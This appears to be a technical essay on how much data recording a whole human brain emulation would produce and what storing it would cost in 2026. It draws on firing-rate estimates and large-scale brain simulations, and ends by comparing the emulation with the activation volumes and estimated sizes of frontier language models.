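Spikes use energy, so the brain's fuel supply limits how many there can be. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used this limit to estimate the average firing rate in the human cortex. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per minute. About half of that drives the pump that moves sodium and potassium ions back across cell membranes. Keeping cells at their resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10^21 molecules, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for the pumping that follows spikes. One spike requires about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, including its effects on the receiving neurons. With 19 billion cortical neurons and 60 seconds in a minute,

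3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 spikes per neuron per second

This result is a small difference between two large estimates, so a small change to either one changes it a lot. Raising the pump's share of the energy from 50% to 60% nearly doubles the rate, to 0.3 spikes per second. Lennie also assumed 17,500 synapses per neuron, almost twice the ratio in the mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex. The lower ratio would reduce the energy needed per spike and raise the rate to about 0.2. When Lennie changed several assumptions together, all in the same direction, the rate reached 0.94. On the main estimate, an average rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

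The energy argument is less convincing when extended to the whole brain. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* assumes that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate, which gives a whole-brain average of 0.29 spikes per second, with a best guess of 0.1 to 2. This is an average over volume, but the data rate depends on the average over neurons, most of which are in the small cerebellum. In *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) divide 10 watts by the energy needed for every neuron to spike once, assuming 10^15 synapses, and get about one spike per second. With 10^14 synapses, the same calculation gives ten.

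Electrode recordings from living brains usually show higher rates than Lennie's. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* covers 1,854 units in people with implanted electrodes as they navigated a virtual environment. The median rate was 2.0 spikes per second. In the hippocampus, the middle half of the units fired between 0.6 and 4.7 times a second. The rates were log-normally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so the hippocampal figures imply a mean of about 5. The mean determines the volume of data, and a few fast cells raise it far above the median. Some units were groups of cells that the electrodes could not separate, which raises the figures further.

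Electrodes also tend to miss quiet cells. Levenstein and Okun (2022) explain in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* that experimenters used to advance a single metal electrode through the cortex until they found a neuron that was spiking vigorously. AI Impacts corrects for this by dividing such rates by ten, on the grounds that about 90% of neurons are nearly silent. Later evidence suggests that this correction is too large. A glass pipette pressed against a cell can record from it however rarely it fires (*Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*). Levenstein and Okun reanalysed one set of pipette recordings from mouse cortex, in which only 14 of 106 neurons fired less than once every 100 seconds. The curve they fitted to the other neurons has a mean of about 8.5 spikes per second, and the average falls to about 7 when the 14 quiet cells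 are included.

Human neurons probably fire less often than that. Lennie calculates that a spike in human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in rat cortex, while human cortex uses a third as much glucose per gram. An equally unbiased sample of human neurons would be better evidence than either the energy budget or the mouse data.

The cerebellum matters even more for the average. Nearly all of its 69 billion neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have about four excitatory inputs each. Powell, Mathy and colleagues recorded from these cells in awake mice on a treadmill (*Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells*, 2015). While the mice sat still, 27 cells averaged 0.12 spikes per second, and 62% of them did not fire at all. In seven cells that the team kept recording as the mice began to walk, the average rose from 0.09 to 5.3 spikes per second.

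Seven cells in one part of the mouse cerebellum are weak evidence about the 69 billion granule cells in a human brain, and other studies disagree about how often granule cells fire. *Reading out a spatiotemporal population code by imaging neighbouring parallel fibre axons* found that at most 19% of granule cell axons were spontaneously active in anaesthetised mice, and that the active ones fired about 0.4 times a second. But *Model cerebellar granule cells can faithfully transmit modulated firing rate signals* lists rates of 3 to 6 times a second in several other areas of the cerebellum, in cats, rats and mice. The classic theory predicted that few granule cells would be active at once, but according to *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development*, imaging of awake animals has shown large populations active together.

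Weighting each region by its number of neurons, in billions, gives

average rate = (69 × cerebellum + 16 × cortex + 1 × rest) ÷ 86

A rough estimate can ignore the last billion neurons, because they would have to fire 86 times a second to raise the average by one spike per second. With the resting granule-cell rate of 0.12 spikes per second and Lennie's 0.16 for the cortex, the average is 0.13. Replacing the cortical figure with the mouse rate of 7 raises it to 1.4. If every granule cell fired as fast as those of the walking mice and the cortex averaged one spike per second, the average would be 4.4. One spike per neuron per second is therefore a reasonable working value, with 0.1 and 10 as generous limits. The true figure would also depend on what the emulated person was doing.

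### Recording the spikes

A spike can be stored as the number of the neuron that fired and the time when it did. The neuron's number takes 37 bits, which in an 8-byte entry leaves 27 for the time, enough to count 134 million steps, or 3.7 hours at 0.1 milliseconds per step, before the program has to start a new file. At one spike per neuron per second,

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 1 spike × 8 bytes = 6.9 × 10^11 bytes per second

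or about 0.7 terabytes per second (a terabyte is 10^12 bytes). A simulated day takes 59 petabytes. Writing the time once per step, followed by a 5-byte number for each neuron that fired, would cut the rate to 0.43 terabytes per second.

A simpler format stores one bit per neuron per millisecond, 1 for a spike and 0 for silence:

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 1,000 bits ÷ 8 = 1.1 × 10^13 bytes per second

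Recording one bit per neuron per millisecond produces 11 terabytes per second, whatever the firing rate. If neurons average one spike per second, 99.9% of those bits are zeros. A list that uses 8 bytes per spike is smaller as long as neurons average fewer than about 16 spikes per second.

All those zeros make the record easy to compress, and information theory gives a limit to how far compression can go. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so rare events carry more than common ones. If a neuron has a probability p of firing in any given millisecond, the average information per millisecond is its entropy:

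H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a neuron fires once per second on average, the probability p of a spike in any given millisecond is 0.001. Recording a spike then takes about 10 bits, and recording a silent millisecond takes about 0.0014 bits. One spike and 999 silent milliseconds add up to 11.4 bits per second for each neuron, or 9.8 × 10^11 bits (0.12 terabytes) per second for 86 billion neurons. If the neurons fire independently and at random at this rate, no lossless compression method can do better on average.

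Real neurons fire at different rates. If the rates varied as widely as in the mouse data of Levenstein and Okun, around the same average of one spike per second, the limit would fall by a little over a tenth. Neurons also influence one another, so a compression program could use the activity of some to predict that of others, but how much this would save across a whole brain is unknown. With finer time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the limit rises to 0.16 terabytes per second and the yes-or-no record becomes ten times larger.

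### Recording voltages and synapses

A spike record omits the changes in voltage that do not reach the threshold, which would show how close a neuron came to firing. Saving every cell's voltage a thousand times a second, at 2 bytes each, takes

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 1,000 samples × 2 bytes = 1.7 × 10^14 bytes per second

or 172 terabytes per second. Two bytes distinguish 65,536 levels, about 0.002 millivolts apart over a range of 150 millivolts, which is ample. Saving all five compartments of each neuron in the more complex 2025 scenario would take 860 terabytes per second.

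Synapses are far more numerous. One 4-byte variable for each of 10^14 synapses, saved a thousand times a second, takes

10^14 synapses × 1,000 samples × 4 bytes = 4 × 10^17 bytes per second

or 400 petabytes per second, and ten times that with 10^15 synapses. At 400 petabytes per second, the emulation would fill the world's estimated digital storage of 2025 in about 11 hours.

Most of that record would be redundant. With the simpler synapse models, the operators could save each value only when a spike arrives and calculate its decay between spikes. If each synapse receives one spike per second, this takes 400 terabytes per second, a thousandth as much. The operators could store the values in the same order as the spike list, so they wouldn't need to store separate addresses.

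| What the operators save | At 0.1 spikes per second | At 1 spike per second | At 10 spikes per second | One simulated day at 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy limit for spikes, 1 ms | 0.016 TB/s | 0.12 TB/s | 0.87 TB/s | 11 petabytes |
| Spike list, 8 bytes each | 0.07 TB/s | 0.7 TB/s | 7 TB/s | 59 petabytes |
| One bit per neuron per ms | 11 TB/s | 11 TB/s | 11 TB/s | 0.9 exabytes |
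| Voltage of every neuron, 1 kHz | 172 TB/s | 172 TB/s | 172 TB/s | 15 exabytes |
| One variable per synapse, at each spike's arrival | 40 TB/s | 400 TB/s | 4,000 TB/s | 35 exabytes |
| One variable per synapse, 1 kHz | 400,000 TB/s | 400,000 TB/s | 400,000 TB/s | 35 zettabytes |

The synapse rows assume 10^14 synapses. Operators could also save the voltages of a sample of neurons. Recording a million neurons at 1 kilohertz would produce 2 gigabytes per second, or 173 terabytes per simulated day.

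### What the storage would cost in 2026

*The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in September that hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price because of demand from AI data centres. Sales figures from Seagate, one of the largest makers of hard drives, give a rough price per terabyte. According to *Seagate HAMRing customers* (Mellor, 2026), the company shipped 218 exabytes in one quarter and had revenues of $3.6 billion, or about $16.50 per terabyte. According to *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Seagate's earnings call, the figures for the quarter that ended on 2 October were 220 exabytes and $4.23 billion, or about $19 per terabyte.

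At $19 per terabyte, the drives to store the spike list for one simulated day would cost about $1.1 million. Storing a day of voltages would cost $280 million, and a day of synapse variables recorded at 1 kilohertz would cost about $660 billion. These prices don't include servers, electricity or backup copies.

The supply of drives is also a constraint. The spike list for a simulated year is about 22 exabytes, a tenth of what Seagate ships in a quarter. Storing a simulated year of voltages would take more than six years of Seagate's shipments at the October rate. 鲍 reports that most of Seagate's supply of high-capacity data-centre drives is already committed through 2028.

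The drives also have to write fast enough. Seagate's newest drives hold 44 terabytes and would take about two days to fill at 250 megabytes per second, a typical speed for large hard drives. An array with room for more than two days of an emulation running at normal speed is therefore fast enough to record it at any data rate. For shorter recordings, the writing speed determines the number of drives. The spike list would need about 2,750 drives, the yes-or-no record 43,000 and the voltages 690,000. The synapse variables at 1 kilohertz would need 1.6 billion.

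Memory is faster but much smaller. The fast memory of the supercomputer El Capitan could store only about two hours of the spike list, 31 seconds of voltages or 14 milliseconds of synapse variables, even if it held nothing else.

### Saving occasional states and recomputing the rest

The operators could save the emulation's full state from time to time instead of recording continuously, then rerun it from a saved state to examine a particular period. They would also need to save all its external inputs and the seeds for its random number generators.

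The saved states take up most of the space. Each is 2 petabytes, within the range estimated for the 2025 scenarios, and costs $38,000 to store at the October price. Saving one every 48 minutes would take as much space as the spike list. Saving one an hour would take slightly less, and would let the operators recover every variable, including the synapses.

The sensory inputs are small by comparison. If three million sensory nerve fibres each carried ten spikes per second, a list of those spikes would take up about 21 terabytes a day. Operators who also simulated the body and surroundings could recompute most of these inputs too, and save only what came from outside the simulation, such as a visitor's words.

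Recording an emulation's random numbers would take almost no space, because they can be regenerated. Many real synapses fail to release their transmitter when a spike arrives (Lennie assumed that half do), and an emulation might imitate this by drawing a random number each time. Saving every outcome as one bit would take 12.5 terabytes per second for 10^14 synapses at one spike per second. But computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, and always gives the same sequence for the same seed, so the operators would only have to save the seed. They should make each draw depend on the seed, the synapse's number and the time step, so that the result does not change when processors reach the synapses in a different order.

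This method needs less storage but more computing. If states are saved hourly, a randomly chosen moment is on average half an hour after the last saved state. At 10^19 FLOP per second of simulated time, recomputing that half hour takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or nearly three hours on El Capitan at full speed. If chip hire cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and the emulation ran at normal speed, the half hour would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If moving data between memory and processors made the emulation 300 times slower, it would cost $3 million to $12 million.

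The best interval between saved states depends on how often people want to look back. Let D be the length of the recording in hours, T the interval, k the cost of storing one state, n the number of replays and c the cost of recomputing one simulated hour. Then

total cost = kD/T + ncT/2

and the cheapest interval is

T = √(2kD/(nc))

For a simulated day with k at $38,000 and c at $40,000, the cheapest option for a single replay is to save a state about every seven hours, for a total cost of $270,000. For a hundred replays, the best interval is 41 minutes and the total is $2.7 million, more than twice the cost of storing the spike list. For anyone who expects to consult the spikes often, it makes sense to store them and recompute only the larger quantities.

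### Why an exact replay needs identical arithmetic

A replay reproduces the original run only if every calculation gives exactly the same bits. Computers round decimal numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0 because rounding loses the 1, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. An emulated neuron may have to add currents from thousands of synapses, and on a machine with many processors the currents can arrive in a different order on each run.

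The resulting errors are tiny, but one can change whether a voltage crosses the threshold in this time step or the next. The changed spike then affects every neuron that receives it. If the brain is chaotic, as Sandberg and Bostrom expect, the difference keeps growing. If differences doubled every 10 milliseconds, an error in the last digit of a 32-bit number would grow to the size of the number itself in about a quarter of a second. The replay would still be a plausible run of the same brain, but the emulated person might think or say something else, so the replay could not show why the original run went as it did.

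To avoid this, the programmers could fix the order of every addition, or use whole-number arithmetic, where order makes no difference as long as the totals fit in the available space. They would also have to preserve the exact software, and either keep the same type of chip or make sure a new one rounded the same way. All this may make the emulation slower. Hardware faults could still flip a bit without anyone noticing. To detect this, the operators could save a checksum of the state every simulated second and compare it with the checksum at the same point in the replay. A checksum is a short number that would almost certainly differ if any bit had changed.

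Many replays would take much less computation if the operators stored a list of spikes as well as saved states. To recover the voltage of one neuron, a researcher would need its state at the last save, its connections and the spikes that reached it since then, but would not have to run the rest of the brain. Divided equally among the neurons, 10^19 FLOP per second is about 10^8 each, so replaying an hour of one neuron's activity takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP, which a laptop could do in a few seconds. The list would have to be sorted by neuron. Otherwise, the researcher would have to search 2.5 petabytes for each hour of activity to find the right spikes. The operators would also have to save any other influences on the neuron, such as neuromodulator levels and the random seed for its synapses. Small rounding differences should matter much less than in a replay of the whole brain, because the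 recorded spikes keep the neuron's inputs correct and its errors cannot spread through the network and come back.

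## Brain simulations that have been run at large scale

Two groups have simulated networks of 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate for a human brain, and others have simulated smaller networks in more detail. These simulations show how much memory such programs need in practice and how fast they run, but they are not evidence that anyone can emulate a person, because the programs set most of the wiring at random.

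### Two networks with as many neurons as a human brain

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022, published in a journal in 2024) ran their network on 14,012 GPUs. They used MRI scans of a team member to divide the brain into 23,863 voxels, and gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used diffusion imaging, a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, to set the probability that a neuron in one voxel connects to a neuron in another, and the program then drew the individual connections at random. The model uses simple integrate-and-fire neurons and a time step of one millisecond, and does not include learning at the synapses.

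The paper gives a total of 47.8 trillion synapses. But it also gives an average of 100 inputs per neuron in the cerebellum and 1,000 per neuron elsewhere, which implies 23.9 trillion, exactly half as many. The printed total may count two types of receptor for each connection. Both totals are well below 10^14.

One simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons averaged 7 spikes per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes and 118.8 seconds at 30. A straight line through these three points suggests that a simulated second would take 45 to 50 seconds even if no neuron fired. At a more realistic one spike per second, the network would therefore run about 50 times slower than a living brain. Older simulations were much slower. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier paper on the same project, lists a run of 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer that took 2,482 seconds per simulated second.

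The largest run so far is from September 2026. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the nodes, or separate computers, in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their method was much the same, with integrate-and-fire neurons, fixed synapses and connection probabilities from diffusion imaging, but they added a transmission delay for each connection. They left out learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its constants across a whole brain. The main phase of the computation took roughly 2,900 seconds in their scaling tests. The paper does not include the length of simulated time, so readers can't calculate the slowdown from it.

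### The projection for JUPITER

The largest run in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The team also extrapolated to a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had shown a network of that size running on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, but the paper reports no such run.

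The estimates for larger networks come from four GPUs, each of which built only the part of the full network it would hold. This measured memory use and construction time, but not how fast the network would run, because no neurons fired.

The memory estimate is plausible, though memory would be tight. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), JUPITER has 23,536 GPUs with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, for a total of 2.3 petabytes. That is 23 bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses, compared with 25 bytes per synapse in the run on Leonardo.

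### A mouse cortex in finer detail

A Japanese and American team used a smaller brain and a much more detailed model. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes their simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has about 9 million neurons, each a tree of several hundred compartments. The developers of Neulite, the program that ran it, say they used a "perisomatic" model, in which the voltage-sensitive ion channels sit around the cell body and the dendrites conduct passively. Even this simulation therefore simplifies the dendrites.

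Each simulated second took at most 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who co-led the project, told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The team achieved this speed by spreading the model across many nodes. Feng and colleagues report that it used 145,728, which works out at about 62 neurons per node. Memory did not limit the simulation, and Arkhipov expects a whole macaque brain of 6 billion neurons to fit on the same machine.

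Feng and colleagues also give an estimated computing rate for the mouse simulation of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If that rate applies to the 32-second run, then

7.31 × 10^15 × 32 ÷ (9 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per neuron per simulated second

At this rate, simulating 86 billion neurons would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. That is 200 times the 2025 estimate for a human emulation, which assumed five compartments per neuron instead of hundreds.

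| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Memory available | Slowdown | Activity published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scale, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 0.22 petabytes | 65 to 119 times | Mainly averages for each voxel |
| Human scale, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 18,432 LineShine nodes | 10.6 petabytes | Not given | Spikes of 5,638 neurons |
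| Random network, Golosio and colleagues | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Single-point neurons | 1,024 Leonardo GPUs | 0.066 petabytes | Shown only as a graph | Mainly performance measurements |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 145,728 nodes | 4.7 petabytes | Up to 32 times | Video of 1% of neurons |

A small network does not necessarily run faster than a large one, because researchers usually give larger networks more chips. Golosio and colleagues ran a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons, about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons, that took about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate ten seconds of activity. If all the cores were busy, the simulation ran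 about 94 times slower than real time, and so was slower than Lu and colleagues' 86-billion-neuron network at its lowest firing rate.

### Why faster arithmetic would not help much

Feng and colleagues' program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP per second on nodes with a combined theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10^18, so it used about 1% of their arithmetic capacity. The mouse simulation used less than 2% of Fugaku's arithmetic capacity. Some of the remaining time went on work that does not count as FLOP, such as looking up addresses, but the processors could have done far more arithmetic if the data had reached them sooner.

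Memory determines the smallest machine that can run a network. Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes for the whole brain. Those nodes have 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, so the model took up at most 27 bytes per synapse. Lu and colleagues had less than 5 bytes per synapse, and they also found that memory determined how many neurons each GPU could hold. According to Golosio and colleagues, Lu and colleagues' program could run with so little memory because it does not store information about individual synapses.

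Finding the synapses can take a lot of memory. When a spike arrives, each part of the machine has to check whether the sending neuron has any targets there. According to JARA's *Ready for Exascale*, every node in older programs stored at least one bit for this purpose for each neuron in the network. At one bit per neuron, a list for 86 billion neurons takes 10.8 gigabytes. Feng and colleagues ran 16 copies of their program on each node, so the lists alone would have filled 172 of each node's 576 gigabytes. The team instead kept entries only for neurons that had local targets, which cut total memory use by 35% in a test on 0.78% of the brain.

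A second method cut memory use to 21.8%. The program regenerated the synapses from a random seed each time a neuron fired, instead of storing them, and got the same targets, strengths and delays every time. This would not work for an emulation, because the synapses of a scanned brain do not come from a random number generator and no short formula could reproduce them. So the reduction to 21.8% is a poor guide to the memory an emulation would need, but the 27 bytes per synapse is a useful check on the calculated figures of 8 to 21 bytes.

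Reading the memory is also slow, because a spike activates synapses whose target neurons are scattered across memory, and the processor does only a little arithmetic on each synapse before moving to the next. Feng and colleagues sped this up by placing the synapses and their index in each node's fastest memory, and fetching the next synapse while the processor was still working on the current one.

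The links between nodes are slower still. On JUPITER, the main processor and the GPU within one chip can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, but a node with four such chips can exchange data with the rest of the machine at only about 100 gigabytes per second. Spike messages are also too small to use such links efficiently. In the human-scale run on LineShine, the average message was 357 bytes long, and a typical process (one running copy of the program) had to send messages to about 19,000 others. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so sending these messages one at a time would use about 4% of the available bandwidth.

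Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages that were going the same way and passed them along in several hops. They also took advantage of the time a spike takes to travel down an axon. If a spike is not due for many time steps, the machine can send it in the background while the processors do other work. Together, these changes improved the program's overall performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard communication software.

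This only works while each node has enough computing to do as it waits for messages. The whole-brain network achieved 94% of the ideal speed-up when the team went from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes. A network half the size achieved only 71% on 18,432 nodes, because each node ran out of other work before its messages arrived. So beyond some point, adding nodes no longer brings a simulation much closer to the speed of a living brain.

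The imbalance is likely to get worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, computing speed grows by a factor of 3, memory reading speed by 1.6 and link speed by 1.4. If those rates continued for a decade, arithmetic would become 243 times faster, memory reading about 10 times and links about 5 times. Memory capacity is less of a problem at the lower count of 2 × 10^14 synapses, because El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory could hold that many at 27 bytes each. With 10^15 synapses, it would have only 5.4 bytes for each.

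### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers are designed to avoid much of this data movement, saving time and energy. They consist of many small processors, each with its own memory beside it, and their hardware is event-driven. Ordinary computers can run event-driven programs too, but they still have to fetch each synapse's data from a separate memory chip.

Intel gives the capacity of Hala Point, a neuromorphic system announced in 2024, as 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines could hold a human brain's neurons, but nearly 800 would be needed to hold 10^14 synapses. These figures are capacities, not results from a brain simulation. Lu and colleagues doubt that current neuromorphic systems, including Intel's Loihi chips and the British SpiNNaker machines, could easily handle a human-scale network. They cite a lack of hardware and the brain's irregular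 long-range connections, which still have to pass through links between chips.

An emulation would be no easier to record on event-driven hardware, because its state would be scattered across a huge number of small memories, and copying it out would take up capacity on the same links that carry the spikes.

### How little of the wiring comes from a real brain

In the network of Lu and colleagues, about 0.72% of the possible pairs of voxels have any connection, so roughly 4 million connection probabilities specify the long-range wiring of a network with 47.8 trillion synapses. The program used these probabilities to choose at random which neuron connects to which, so the network lacks anything the volunteer had learned that depends on particular synapses. Diffusion imaging also cannot show in which direction a fibre carries signals.

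Lu and colleagues compared their model with the volunteer's brain using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough sign of neural activity. At rest, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93. The team had adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses to follow those same measurements, which makes the correlation less impressive.

A picture-rating task was a harder test. The team fitted the model's input to the measured signals in one visual region and let activity spread from there. The correlation between simulated and measured signals was over 0.98 in the fitted region, but it averaged 0.53 across the brain and fell to 0.35 in the brainstem. The team could also predict the volunteer's ratings moderately well from the simulated activity, with a correlation of 0.575 over 30 trials. So the large-scale wiring carries some information about where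 activity goes. But a functional MRI signal averages over millions of neurons, and many different patterns of spikes could produce the same signal. Lu and colleagues say that the fit at this resolution is of limited use for validating the model.

The mouse simulation models neurons better but has similar gaps, since it lacks learning, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Arkhipov told GeekWire that getting such a model to run does not guarantee that it is accurate or complete. In May 2026 the Allen Institute wrote that a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre and was probably a few decades away.

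### What the teams recorded

None of the human-scale or mouse-cortex teams published a full record of its network's activity. Lu and colleagues mostly reported one predicted MRI signal per voxel. At one value every 0.8 seconds, the interval between their scans, that is about 30,000 numbers per simulated second. The network produced at least 600 billion spikes in the same time. Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels, or one in 15 million of the network's neurons. The video in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows 1% of the mouse neurons, for clarity. The teams may have saved more than they published.

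Write speed would not have prevented Lu and colleagues from saving every spike. At 7 spikes per second per neuron and 8 bytes per spike, their network would produce 4.8 terabytes per simulated second. Each simulated second took 65 seconds to compute, so they would have had to write 74 gigabytes per second. Divided among 3,503 nodes, that is 21 megabytes per second each, less than a tenth of what one hard drive can write. Recording does slow a simulation, though. When Golosio and colleagues switched off spike recording, their runs took about 20% less time.

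A more likely reason is that a full record would have been of little use, because no one can measure billions of neurons in a living brain to compare it with. Where the wiring is random, a single model neuron also doesn't correspond to any particular neuron in the volunteer's brain, and its spikes matter only as part of an average. Complete output is more useful for checking software. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) describes a simulator whose developers checked the full output of large artificial networks, though each run covered only a tenth of a simulated second.

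## Frontier language models by the same measures

Anyone can download an open-weight language model, and its developer usually publishes its dimensions. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them for each token. The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, the length of the list of numbers each layer takes in. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the company's largest model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. It has 93 layers and the same width.

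Kimi K3 was the world's largest open model when it came out in July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Its November successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters. *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI, described it as the biggest model anyone had released for download. No larger one seems to have followed by early December.

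Kimi K3's parameters are in a 4-bit format, so they fill about 1.4 terabytes, plus a little for the format's scaling factors. A single hard drive could hold many copies.

A model's size is only a loose guide to its ability. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in a sparsely read memory module. Before the final stages of training, it roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters. The most capable closed models could therefore be smaller than the largest open ones.

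### Estimating the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, but Elon Musk gives figures for the Grok models. The Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports 1.5 trillion parameters for Grok 4.5, and IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) 2 trillion for Grok 4.6. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk said in April that models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training. Either could become Grok 5, which was still unreleased in early December.

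Outsiders have to infer the size of the other companies' models from the models' behaviour. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this by testing how many obscure facts a model can recall. Unlike the answer to a logic puzzle, the year a minor museum opened can't be worked out, so a model has to have stored it, which takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from the capital of Portugal to the specialism of little-cited computer scientists.

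Among open models of known size, the score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In the first version of the paper, the line was

A = 0.147 × log₁₀ N + 0.132

where A is the score and N the number of parameters in billions. Li tested closed models on the same questions and solved the equation for N, which gave 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. The method is very sensitive to small errors, because N grows exponentially with the score. On this line, a score that is 0.05 too high makes the estimate 2.2 times too large.

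Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis from Li's published code and found that its scoring didn't match the paper's description. Each wrong answer lost a point, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative average in a tier. According to the paper, negative averages stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know the answer. With the negative averages restored, scores for models below a billion parameters dropped from about 0.05 to −0.39, while scores for those above 500 billion dropped only from 0.57 to 0.51. The corrected line was therefore much steeper, so a lead of 0.1 over the open models implied 2.3 times as many parameters, rather than 4.8 times.

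They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. After both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence warn against treating this as the model's true size. They see the sixfold drop as evidence that the method is unreliable, though they think the idea behind it is sound.

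Li has since revised the paper, removing the penalty for wrong answers and 89 of the questions. The new estimates are 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters, so even these ranges may be too narrow. The estimates for the Claude Opus models fall from 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes this to the later versions declining to answer more often, and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

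Musk's statements allow a rough check of Li's estimates. 新智元 reports that the 6-trillion-parameter model is twice the size of the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion parameters for each. Li estimates 2.1 and 2.0 trillion, with ranges that easily include 3 trillion. That is encouraging, but it is only one check, against a figure that nobody outside the company can confirm. For GPT-5.5, a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion is about as precise as the evidence allows. The brain would then have between 7 and 670 synapses for each of the model's parameters.

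### How many activations a token produces

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published dimensions are enough to calculate how much internal activity it produces. Saving the list of numbers that each layer takes in gives

61 layers × 7,168 = 437,248 values per token

At 2 bytes each, that is 0.87 megabytes per token. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for one user, that comes to 44 megabytes per second. Kimi K3 would produce 67 megabytes per second because it has more layers.

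DeepSeek-V4-Pro complicates this because its residual stream consists of four lists of 7,168 numbers instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the rule for updating them:

X′ = B·X + C·F(A·X)

Here X holds the four lists, A combines them into the single list that the layer F takes as input, C distributes the layer's output among the four, and B mixes the old lists with one another. A record of the whole stream is therefore four times as large, at 1.75 million values or 3.5 megabytes per token. Each layer's input is still a single list of 7,168 numbers, so a researcher who saves only those inputs would record 44 megabytes per second. Each layer has an attention part and an experts part, and saving the input to both would double that rate.

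The numbers computed inside the layers are more numerous. Each layer contains 384 small networks called experts. The model chooses six for each token and always uses a seventh, shared one. An expert has 3,072 internal units, each of which produces one number, so the active experts add

61 × 7 × 3,072 = 1.31 million values per token

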